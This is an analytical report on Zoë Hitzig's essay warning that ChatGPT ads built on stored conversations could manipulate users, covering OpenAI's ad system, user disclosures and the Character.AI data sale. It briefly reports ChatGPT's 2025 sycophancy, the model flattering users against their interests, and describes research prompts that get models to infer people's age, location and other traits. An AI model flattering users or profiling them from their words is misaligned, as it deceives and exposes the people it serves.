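# Zoë Hitzig's argument that ads built on ChatGPT conversations could manipulate users

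## Hitzig's resignation and the argument of her essay

In February 2026 the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, because of its plans for advertising. She explained her reasons in a guest essay in The New York Times. She argued that people had told ChatGPT things they tell few other people, and that ads built on those conversations could manipulate them. She worried that advertising income would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own limits on ads, though she did not object to advertising itself.

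Hitzig left on Monday 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT the same day. Her essay came out on Wednesday 11 February. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, also carried the full text.

Hitzig had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where by her own account she guided some early safety policies and helped shape how the company built and priced its models. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI and the Concentration of Power*, a notice for a talk she gave at Harvard, mentions a 2023 doctorate in economics, research on privacy and transparency in markets, and two poetry collections. She was a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows from 2023 to 2026. Her staff profile at the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, *Zoë Hitzig*, lists the study *How People Use ChatGPT* among her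 work, along with a paper on auction rules that protect bidders' privacy.

Hitzig knew the subject well, but her essay discloses no internal documents or plans for future ads. Her one allegation about how OpenAI already runs ChatGPT relies on press reports ("it has been reported"). An outsider could have written nearly all of the argument and can check nearly all of it.

Hitzig has since joined a competitor, Anthropic. On 11 March, the company announced a research body called the Anthropic Institute and named her among its first hires, to connect its economics work to the training of its models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, carries no ads, and the company had advertised that fact during the Super Bowl on the weekend before she resigned, so her present employer gains if people believe her. That doesn't make her argument wrong, but it is a reason to rely more on evidence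 than on her standing as a former insider. The essay is not especially favourable to Anthropic. She writes that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy, so its promise to stay free of ads settles little.

### The ads OpenAI launched

OpenAI had published its advertising rules on 16 January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads would appear at the bottom of answers and be clearly labelled. The company would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. Under a rule it called "answer independence", ads would stay separate from ChatGPT's answers and would not influence them.

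The test that began on 9 February covered logged-in adults in the United States on the two cheapest tiers, Free and the $8-a-month Go. In the launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI ruled out ads near discussions of health, mental health or politics, and for users it believed to be under 18. Advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. Users could avoid ads by paying for a higher tier, or by staying on the free one and accepting fewer messages a day.

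Hitzig's argument depends more on how OpenAI chooses an ad than on where the ad appears. OpenAI chooses a contextual ad using the current conversation and basic facts such as the user's rough location. In OpenAI's own example, someone who asks for recipes sees an ad for a meal kit. A personalised ad also draws on past chats, the memories that ChatGPT keeps about a user, or how that user reacted to earlier ads. If the person asking for recipes had mentioned a month ago that a separation had left them cooking for one, a contextual system would have no access to that remark, but a personalised system might use it to choose a different meal kit or to show the ad on a different evening.

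In January OpenAI spoke of ads "based on your current conversation", which describes contextual ads, but it also promised to let users turn personalisation off. By the launch 24 days later, it was matching ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. These ads were personalised, though users could change their settings to stop OpenAI from using their old chats and memories.

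Hitzig warns about advertising "built on that archive", meaning the chats that a chatbot company stores about its users and the memories it draws from them. Purely contextual ads, which draw only on the current conversation, would not use the archive. Her worry would still partly apply to them, since a user can confide a lot in a single long conversation, but an advertising system would have much less information to use.

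### The argument step by step

In the text that DT Next carried, the reasoning runs as follows. Her hedges matter, so they stay in.

1. For several years people have confided in ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their religious beliefs. They did so "in part because" they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda.
2. Advertising built on these confidences "creates a potential for manipulating users". Nobody yet has the tools to understand how such manipulation would work, let alone to prevent it.
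3. The first version of the ads will "probably" follow OpenAI's rules on labels, on placement and on leaving answers alone.
4. Later versions may not, because OpenAI is building a business with strong incentives to override those rules.
5. Facebook went that way. It promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and gave up both under pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product.
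6. The same erosion "may already be under way" at OpenAI. The company reportedly tries to raise the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, "likely" by making the model more flattering.
7. Ads can nevertheless pay for people who could never afford the $200 to $250 a month that the top subscriptions cost. The choice between ads and exclusion is a false one, and the question worth asking is which structures should govern the ads.

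Hitzig ends her argument by proposing three options: a surcharge on business customers to subsidise access for everyone else, a board with binding power over how conversation data is used, and a trust or cooperative that would control the data on users' behalf.

Steps 1 and 2 concern what ads could do to people, while steps 3 to 6 concern what OpenAI will do under pressure. Hitzig presents them as one argument, and they do support each other, but either danger could exist without the other. The rules she lists in step 3 cover labels, placement and influence on answers. None of them stops OpenAI from using the archive to choose an ad, which it was doing from the first day of the test, so the danger in step 2 would remain even if the company followed every rule. OpenAI could also let sponsors influence ChatGPT's answers without using anybody's old chats. The two dangers therefore call for different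 evidence. The first depends on whether private disclosures make ads work by exploiting people's judgement instead of informing it, which is roughly what "manipulation" means here, and the second on whether commercial pressure weakens a company's rules over time.

The argument depends most on step 2, which has the least support. Hitzig gives no example of a manipulative ad, cites no experiment and does not say where persuasion becomes manipulation. Her remark about missing tools also makes the claim hard to test, because if nobody can recognise the harm, a year without visible harm would be weak evidence that the ads are harmless. She does claim only a potential for manipulation, and she was writing a newspaper essay. Still, the essay offers nothing to persuade a reader who doubts that a well-targeted ad for a meal kit manipulates anyone.

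The complaint in step 1 is also strongest for chats from before February 2026, when people had no reason to expect that their words would one day help to select an ad. People who keep confiding in ChatGPT once it shows ads labelled "sponsored" are in a different position, at least if they understand what the label implies. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* cites a Forrester survey in which 83% of respondents said they would continue with the free tier despite ads. That figure doesn't measure candour, though, and people might keep using ChatGPT but confide in it less.

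Step 6 depends on the exact wording of a rule. Hitzig describes OpenAI's principles as forbidding the company to optimise engagement solely to generate more advertising revenue. In January, OpenAI published the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". This is broader than her version because it applies whatever the motive, but narrower because it covers time and not the number of daily users, which is the measure in the reports she relies on. A company could work hard to bring people back every day and still comply with the letter of that sentence, though it might violate the spirit.

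ChatGPT's best-known bout of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests, came in 2025, according to Gizmodo. ChatGPT had no ads then, so advertising revenue could not have been the motive. If OpenAI did put growth ahead of its users' interests, the ordinary pressure to grow was enough to make it do so. This partly supports Hitzig's argument, since advertising revenue may lead such a company to compromise those interests further. But it weakens the suggestion that advertising causes the harm.

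In step 4, Hitzig doesn't say when the rules would give way or which would go first. Tangermann offers some support for her prediction in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort" two years earlier. The company's attitude to ads had clearly changed, but deciding to have ads is different from breaking a promise about how to run them, which is what she predicts.

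### What the headlines added

Hitzig writes that she does not think ads are immoral. She does not accuse OpenAI of selling chats to advertisers or claim that ads in ChatGPT have manipulated anyone. OpenAI had been testing those ads for only two days when her essay appeared.

Much of the coverage used stronger language than Hitzig did. Windows Central's *ChatGPT is becoming a tool for "manipulating users"* said that ChatGPT ads "will manipulate users", while she wrote only of a potential. Tangermann's headline said she quit in disgust, though she described her feelings as "deep reservations". CNN (2026) opened its story by applying her words about manipulation to "the technology", but her essay applies them to advertising built on the archive of ChatGPT conversations, not to chatbots in general. Even the essay's title in The New York Times, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit",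 is more definite than its text, which says only that the erosion "may" have begun.

Two articles about Hitzig's essay contain errors that change its substance. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarises her views but includes a comparison with Google's search ads and a reference to internal warnings about flattery, neither of which is in the essay. It also reports as fact that OpenAI optimises for engagement, which Hitzig had attributed to press reports. Gizmodo correctly reported that she objects to the use of the data and not to ads themselves, but wrongly said that OpenAI had promised a "firewall" between conversations and ads. OpenAI promised to keep conversations from advertisers, but its own system reads them to choose the ads. Readers who believe in the firewall will think Hitzig is predicting that OpenAI will one day start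 using chats for advertising, when the company had announced on the day she resigned that it was already doing so.

### OpenAI's response and her later statements

OpenAI did not immediately respond when CNN asked for comment on the day the essay appeared, and no direct public reply to Hitzig has turned up since. Its executives did make comments to other people that week that are relevant to her argument.

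The most relevant comment came from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who had signed the January rules and had earlier helped to build Facebook's advertising business. In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath (2026), published on the same day as the essay, she said that ads in ChatGPT would look much more like Google's "intent-based" system than like Facebook's. An intent-based system responds to what a person is trying to find or buy at that moment, so it has less need of a long personal history. If ChatGPT's ads develop that way, the parallel with Facebook is weaker. But the system OpenAI launched already used past chats and past reactions to ads, so it was not purely intent-based.

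Simo also expected ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue, "probably forever". This bears directly on step 4, because a company that earns most of its money elsewhere has less reason to relax its rules for advertisers, although a minority share of a very large income can still be a lot of money. Heath thought Simo's claim was worth testing because OpenAI was considering a stock market listing.

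In response to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which showed ads interrupting private conversations, Altman said that OpenAI would "obviously never run ads" that way. This does little to answer Hitzig, who expected OpenAI to behave well at first and argued that such assurances do not last. In late March OpenAI reported early results showing that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. These results count against the idea that ads would quickly put people off ChatGPT, but Hitzig had not predicted that. They provide little evidence about manipulation, because people would have no particular reason to dismiss an ad that had successfully played on their fears.

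GBH's *Do Ads Ruin AI Search Results?*, a radio interview Hitzig gave after the essay, in late February, describes the ads as the last straw for her, which fits the essay's talk of a "slow realisation". An earlier podcast, The Intelligence Horizon's *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here's What She Told Us Weeks Before*, is more informative about her motives. It was recorded while she still worked at the company, and according to its episode notes it covered how the incentives of AI companies and their users can diverge, and the need for strong governance. Her concern therefore came before both the launch of the ads and her move to Anthropic.

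Hitzig has also discussed issues beyond advertising. Her interview for a Harvard Kennedy School podcast covered OpenAI's shift from non-profit to for-profit motives and the role of competition between AI companies. In April, she and the legal scholar Yochai Benkler spoke at the Berkman Klein Center about how AI systems may absorb knowledge that workers and local communities now hold, and concentrate power among those who run the systems.

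## What people tell chatbots and what can be inferred from it

Hitzig's first premise is that ChatGPT's users have created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". The best evidence on how candid they are comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study she helped to write. It put only 1.9% of messages in the category "relationships and personal reflection", which at first sight counts against her premise.

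### How much of the talk is personal

The study covered adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, the researchers drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations. None of them read the messages. They had a language model, GPT-5, sort each message into one of 24 topics, using the ten messages before it as context. They checked its labels against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had volunteered. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, calls this kind of sorting "an art rather than a science" in his newsletter, Forklightning.

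Most of the messages were mundane. Practical guidance made up 28.3%, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Deming uses the 1.9% figure for messages about relationships and feelings to rebut a Harvard Business Review article that had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on posts in online forums, where people presumably describe striking uses and leave out everyday ones such as recipes. Questions about products to buy, the most obvious place for an ad, made up 2.1% of messages, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, so people discussed their relationships and feelings about as often as their shopping.

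Harvard's *The fear* (2025) reports that users were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. The 1.9% about relationships or personal reflection comes to about 49 million a day. For an archive, the number per person matters more. ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At 1.9%, the average user sends one message about relationships or personal reflection every two weeks, or about 25 a year. Individual use will vary widely, with many people sending none and a few sending hundreds.

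Health is harder to pin down, because the study files it together with fitness, beauty and self-care. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives a separate figure of more than 5% of all messages. It adds that one in four regular users asks about healthcare in any given week, and that more than 40 million people do so every day. The difference between 5% of messages and 25% of users helps Hitzig's case a good deal, since it means that a topic can be rare in the traffic and still turn up in a large share of people's histories. (One of OpenAI's numbers looks doubtful. The company speaks of "billions" of healthcare messages a week, but 5% of the 18 billion sent weekly in mid-2025 is 0.9 billion, so either the traffic or the share would have to be more than twice as large.)

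OpenAI has since published data covering a million messages a month up to September 2026. Rijo (2026), who went through all the files for *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that work-related messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Practical guidance, which includes health and fitness, is now the largest category. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) said in February that the shift towards personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. That shift seems to have levelled off, since about 68% of messages were personal in September 2026, compared with the earlier study's figure of 73% for mid-2025.

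The number of weekly users has kept growing, reaching 1.2 billion according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If users still wrote as often and about the same things as in 2025, they would now send roughly 85 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection.

The newer sample leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. Some of them probably did so because they had something to hide, in which case the published shares are a little too low.

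### Disclosures that the topic labels miss

A larger problem with the 1.9% figure is that each message gets only one topic. A request to tidy up a letter to a divorce lawyer could easily count as "writing", and a request to total the figures in a pasted bank statement could count as calculation or data analysis.

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied logs of real conversations with commercial GPT models. They found information that could identify a person, such as a name or an address, in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Translation made up 4.5% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. If the 48% rate held there, translation requests containing identifying details would make up about 2.2% of all messages, more than the whole relationships category. This is only a rough indication, because the two samples differ and a name in a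 translated email is often no secret. Mireshghallah and colleagues also found chats that described sexual preferences or drug habits in detail but contained nothing that a filter for names and addresses would catch.

An earlier study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), examined conversations that people had shared through a browser extension called ShareGPT. The conversations included phone numbers, passport numbers, and whole tables of data that users had pasted in for analysis. People who publish their chats are unusual and probably hold back their most sensitive conversations, so the logs may well understate what others type in private.

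Much of the archive also concerns people who never used ChatGPT, though Hitzig writes only about what users reveal about themselves. In October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare, according to an OpenAI estimate in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A daughter who asks about her father's dementia medicine reveals his diagnosis as well as her own worry, and he has no say in it.

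### Why people confide in a machine

Hitzig says that people were candid "in part because" they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. The experimental evidence better supports a related explanation, that people expect a machine not to judge them. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. They told some participants that the interviewer was automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things and made less effort to look good. They also showed sadness more openly, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

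That experiment varied who was listening but not what the listener stood to gain, which Hitzig's explanation depends on. A direct test would be to tell one group of users that advertisers pay for the chatbot, tell another group nothing, and compare what each group confides.

People also disclose things for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs about agendas or judgement. The ShareGPT study found that people revealed more as a conversation went on, and that ChatGPT sometimes led them to do so. A chatbot does this when it asks for more detail so that it can give better advice. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites earlier work in which human-like traits and persuasive strategies made users likely to disclose more than they intended. This is in slight tension with the finding of Lucas and colleagues, but both could be true, since people may relax because no person is there and then talk freely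 because the chatbot seems human. Some of the ShareGPT users, however, mentioned privacy worries in the chat and worded their prompts to protect themselves.

If people confided in chatbots because they saw no agenda, ads break the understanding on which they spoke, and they will probably become more guarded. If they confided because a machine doesn't judge them, ads don't change that, and they will keep confiding much as before. That would weaken Hitzig's complaint about broken expectations but make her worry about manipulation more pressing, because the archive of their conversations would keep growing after its purpose had changed.

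### How a model infers what nobody told it

A company can also learn things from a chat that the user never stated. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, from which they learn how people's words relate to circumstances such as their age, job and where they live. Given a new piece of text, a model can use those associations to infer the writer's likely circumstances. This takes no special software. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that presents the task as "a guessing game", in which the model reads one person's Reddit comments, reasons step by step and gives its top three guesses for a trait. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses stricter instructions, which forbid guessing from stereotypes, let the model answer "Unknown" and direct it to clues such as the ages of someone's children or the dates of their schooling.

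*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) works through an example message that doesn't state the writer's city or age. The writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout" and about paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. They also say the mall was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and remember coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games.

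The paper infers the writer's city and age. Roundabouts and malls suggest the Gulf, and Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha, Qatar. The memory of coming home from school gives an age of about 28 to 33, assuming the writer was between 12 and 17 in 2010. The inference about the city looks sound, since several clues support it. The age range is too narrow, because the writer could have been a seven-year-old schoolchild in 2010 and would then be about 23 now. The writer probably meant only to complain about traffic, but "a Doha resident in their twenties or early thirties" would still be specific enough for an advertiser.

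The accuracy of such guesses depends on the trait and the material. In the best-known test, described in *SPARC* (2026), Robin Staab and colleagues (2024) used 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight attributes. Their strongest model, GPT-4, got about 85% right with its first guess. People had labelled the profiles by reading them, so the figure partly measures whether the model can match a careful human reader. A company could afford to have a model read the histories of a billion users, though none could pay careful people to do it.

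Results are weaker when a model has less material. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) describes a test in which a model saw only the web ads shown to people, and nothing they had written. It picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, about double the 21% achieved by always choosing the most common bracket, and on average it missed by less than one bracket. It also named the right political party about 42% of the time. Both the model and human judges failed to predict income from ads seen over short periods.

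None of these results covers health or mood. The nearest good evidence is older and comes from social media. In a 2018 study, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues used the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients to predict which of them had a diagnosis of depression in their medical records. The predictions were about as accurate as a screening questionnaire, so they were often right but also often wrong. It is reasonable to expect chats to reveal at least as much, since people write to chatbots about their troubles directly, but that is not a measured result.

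In a survey of 240 Americans, *Beyond PII* found that people were only a little better than chance at judging what a model could infer from a short text. When they tried to rewrite the text to block the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. Removing names and addresses, the usual advice, would not have helped the writer in Doha. Only 5.8% of published research on privacy and language models deals with this kind of inference, according to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025).

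### What OpenAI keeps

According to OpenAI's 2025 help pages, ordinary chats stay in a user's account until the user deletes them. The company then removes them from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. It also deletes "temporary" chats, which never appear in the user's history, after 30 days. Most people seldom delete anything, so OpenAI keeps almost all of their ordinary chats.

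The legal exception proved to be large. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, which later published Hitzig's essay. The order applied to new chats until late September. OpenAI fought it, but during those months had to keep chats even when users deleted them.

Memory makes old chats easier to use. ChatGPT can save short notes about a user, such as a diet or the names of children, and since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on past conversations more generally. A passing remark can now shape an answer months later. Deleting a chat did not remove a note that ChatGPT had already saved from it; the user had to delete the note separately. Memory also makes it easier to infer things a user hasn't said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites work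 showing that a model can work out more about someone over repeated interactions. The traffic complaint from Doha gives a city and a rough age, and a second message about school fees would add children and a hint of income.

OpenAI announced a separate space for health conversations in January 2026, with extra protections for sensitive information (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). By July, users in the United States could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Connecting them is optional, but a lab result leaves much less to infer than a question from a worried user.

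### The plan to sell Character.AI's chats

OpenAI promises not to sell its users' data. The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, suggests that such a promise may not protect users if the company fails. Character.AI's users often talked with the same character for weeks or months, and the company stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and proposed to auction its platform, including the chats.

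The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in November to Character.AI's sale of user data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) lists what they said was for sale: chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Each chat was linked to a profile. Some users, including minors, had shared personal thoughts with characters posing as a "therapist" or a "physician". The company's privacy policy had told all users "we do not sell" personal information. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the only bidder the company had disclosed by then was set up a day before Character.AI picked it.

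Character.AI had set the auction for 1 December, and the attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the plan. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, wanted the court to change the terms. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reported his complaint that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" and that the company was now offering these to the highest bidder without meaningful safeguards.

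Hitzig expects OpenAI's rules to give way under commercial pressure. At Character.AI, bankruptcy was enough to put the archive of chats up for sale, regardless of what the company had promised its users. The comparison is limited, because OpenAI is far from bankruptcy and a buyer that keeps a service running may treat its chats exactly as the old owner did.

### Whether the archive is without precedent

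People have been telling search engines their secrets for more than two decades, and a sceptic could fairly say that Hitzig's argument describes Google just as well. Her co-author, Deming, says of the information-seeking messages in their study that "this is basically the same thing as Google search". Google also still handles far more of these queries. ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached only about 20% of Google's by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of OpenAI's product leads.

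Searches can also be very revealing. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published some 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers. Within days The New York Times had traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Eichstaedt and colleagues showed that ordinary Facebook posts can reveal depression, and even the ads a person sees give some indication of their age and politics. The claim of "no precedent" is therefore wrong if it means that no company had ever held such secrets before.

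Thelma Arnold's case also shows that search logs don't record why someone searched. She had looked up many illnesses, and anyone profiling her from the log would have thought she was ill, but she was looking them up for friends. By contrast, people tend to tell a chatbot the reason for their question because it improves the answer. Deming's example of a typical request for guidance is a 65-year-old who has hurt his left hamstring and wants some stretches. The same person might have typed "hamstring stretches" into Google, and that query would not have revealed his age or whether he was injured or training for a race.

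Hitzig's claim that the archive of ChatGPT conversations is unprecedented holds up better for its form than for its contents. People had already told search engines about the same illnesses and their Facebook friends about the same break-ups. But they had not explained themselves at such length to a company's software, which can ask for missing details. How much more this tells an advertiser is uncertain, because nobody has published a comparison of what the same people's searches, posts and chats reveal about them. The difference may be slight for the roughly three-quarters of messages that ask for facts, practical help or help with writing.

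## How ChatGPT chooses an ad from a conversation

When a user on the Free or Go plan writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI's software reads the conversation, looks for ads that fit it and auctions the space below the answer. Depending on the user's settings and country, the software may also use their older chats, so two people who ask the same question can get different ads.

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published its own account of the system, listed on its *Engineering* page as "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), published the next day, describes the system's stages.

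### From a message to an ad

Suppose a user writes that their back aches every morning and asks which mattress to buy. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. OpenAI's software generates the queries, perhaps "mattress for back pain". An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the system can match "my back aches every morning" with an ad for a "medium-firm hybrid" even though the two share no words.

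Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an example with two numbers per text shows how the matching works. Suppose the chat gets (3, 4), a mattress ad gets (4, 3) and a car-loan ad gets (4, −3). Drawn as arrows on a graph, all three are 5 units long. A common measure of similarity multiplies the numbers pair by pair, adds the results and divides by the product of the two lengths. The mattress ad scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the car-loan ad scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the mattress ad ranks first.

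Comparing a chat with every available ad would take too long, so the system uses approximate-neighbour indexes. These organise the ads in advance so that a search covers only those likely to be close matches, though it sometimes misses the best one.

A language model that OpenAI has trained further then interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, calls it an "orchestrator" that interprets intent over several turns, so earlier remarks can affect the choice as well as the latest one. A model is useful because people often want things they haven't named. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* describes someone who asks how to get to and from Disney World without a car. That person may want a hotel on the monorail line as much as someone who searches for one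 by name.

Each candidate ad must pass checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement (presumably the chance of a click). Other filters apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting choices, spread each campaign's budget over time and remove duplicates. An auction tool, not the language model, determines the placement and price. A final check can still remove an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

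ChatGPT shows the winning ad below its answer, with a neutral introduction that a different model writes. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026), OpenAI's software can also change headlines, resize images, translate text and adjust the link to make an ad more relevant.

The ad services, models and code are separate from those that produce ChatGPT's answers, partly so that a fault in the ad system doesn't delay a reply. The separation also helps keep answers independent of ads. The ad system reads the conversation, but ChatGPT cannot see an ad unless the user chooses to share it.

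Advertisers cannot see the queries used to choose ads, and OpenAI plans no reports on individual prompts, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. This protects any private information a query might contain, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a request became "mattress for back pain" or "mattress for recently divorced woman".

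### How the auction works

OpenAI runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its introduction to the product for advertisers. Each advertiser sets the most it will pay, either per click or per thousand views, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. The system adjusts each bid for the ad's expected relevance. The highest adjusted bid wins, but the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up.

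OpenAI's introduction does not include a formula. In the usual version, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays the runner-up's score divided by its own relevance. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Ad | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luxury mattress brand | $5.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Budget mattress shop | $3.50 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
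| Furniture chain | $3.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The budget shop wins even though the luxury brand bid more. It pays $2.50 per click (2.00 / 0.80), the bid at which it would have tied with the luxury brand.

Relevance can therefore outweigh money, and OpenAI's software determines what is relevant. OpenAI says it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes". Advertisers can ask the system to optimise for conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, in which case the outcome that counts is often a sale. An ad might do well on that measure because it meets a real need or because it reaches people when they are easy to persuade, and data on clicks and purchases alone would not show which.

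### What the system may use

Users can turn personalised ads on or off and choose whether past chats and memory can contribute to them. OpenAI explains both settings in a separate help page, also called *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| Information about the user | Personalisation on, past chats on | Personalisation on, past chats off | Personalisation off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
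| General location and language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ads the user has clicked or hidden, and topics drawn up for advertising | Yes | Yes | No |
| Past chats and memories | Yes | No | No |

Under every setting, the system also considers the ad's text, its landing page and the advertiser's targeting choices. The right-hand column describes what this report calls contextual ads, and the other two describe personalised ads. Turning personalisation off does not reduce the number of ads.

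Personalised ads are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so a user in Paris gets contextual ads. European privacy law is a likely reason, and "initially" suggests that OpenAI may want to introduce personalised ads there later. The exception does not cover Britain, where OpenAI launched ads in August 2026. Advertisers could buy ads directly across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa from the end of that month, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

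Users can see and delete their history of viewed ads and the topics the system has generated about them, though OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove the data from its servers. They can also ask why a particular ad appeared. Temporary chats don't show ads. Clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but if a user shares an ad with ChatGPT and asks about it, later chats may refer to that conversation.

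The settings may not separate old information from new as cleanly as the table suggests. When ChatGPT uses its memory of old chats in an answer, that answer becomes part of the current conversation. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" only among the signals for personalised ads, which implies that the system ignores them when personalisation is off. To ignore them, it would have to identify which parts of an answer came from memory, and the help page does not explain how.

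### Customer lists

Advertisers can steer ads in ChatGPT with "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations where an ad might be relevant. OpenAI treats these hints as guidance and does not promise an exact match. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, describes a test in which the technology news site 404 Media bought two ads, both stating that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats. In its hints, the site asked for people discussing privacy or current technology. Advertisers can also aim ads at people they already know.

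404 Media found that an advertiser could also upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which identify individual phones. OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then target ads to those people or exclude them. Advertisers may upload emails and phone numbers as plain text or hashed, which means scrambled in a way that still allows matching. Meta's system hashes plain lists when an advertiser uploads them, according to Cox. OpenAI did not tell the site whether its own system does the same.

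Cox reports that a list must have more than 25,000 entries before an advertiser can use it to include people. Advertisers can use shorter lists only to exclude them. OpenAI gave a stricter condition in its reply, requiring at least 25,000 matched users. Under that condition, if a shop uploads a list of 50,000 customers and 40% of them use ChatGPT, only 20,000 match, so the shop can't use the list to include people.

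OpenAI also told 404 Media that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), which quotes more of the reply, advertisers cannot see which individuals matched.

The minimum makes it hard to target one person, such as a former spouse, but it does less to stop advertisers from targeting large groups that share something sensitive. A debt-advice firm with enough clients on ChatGPT could in principle aim ads at all of them, even if they had never mentioned debt to the chatbot, unless OpenAI's policies forbid that use. In its reply, OpenAI also mentions "audience bid adjustments", which let an advertiser bid differently for the people on its list.

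Cox acknowledges that this kind of targeting is fairly standard in online advertising, but he sees its use alongside what people type into a chatbot as new. Such targeting may soon become easier. Osmundson (2026), in *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*, relays a report that LiveRamp, which connects businesses' customer records with advertising platforms, is extending its work with OpenAI to customer targeting in ChatGPT.

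OpenAI's help page describes ads as using "information that stays within ChatGPT" and refers to advertisers' "targeting selections", but it doesn't mention uploaded lists. It also doesn't explain whether turning personalisation off stops an advertiser from reaching someone through a list.

### Tracking purchases and reporting to advertisers

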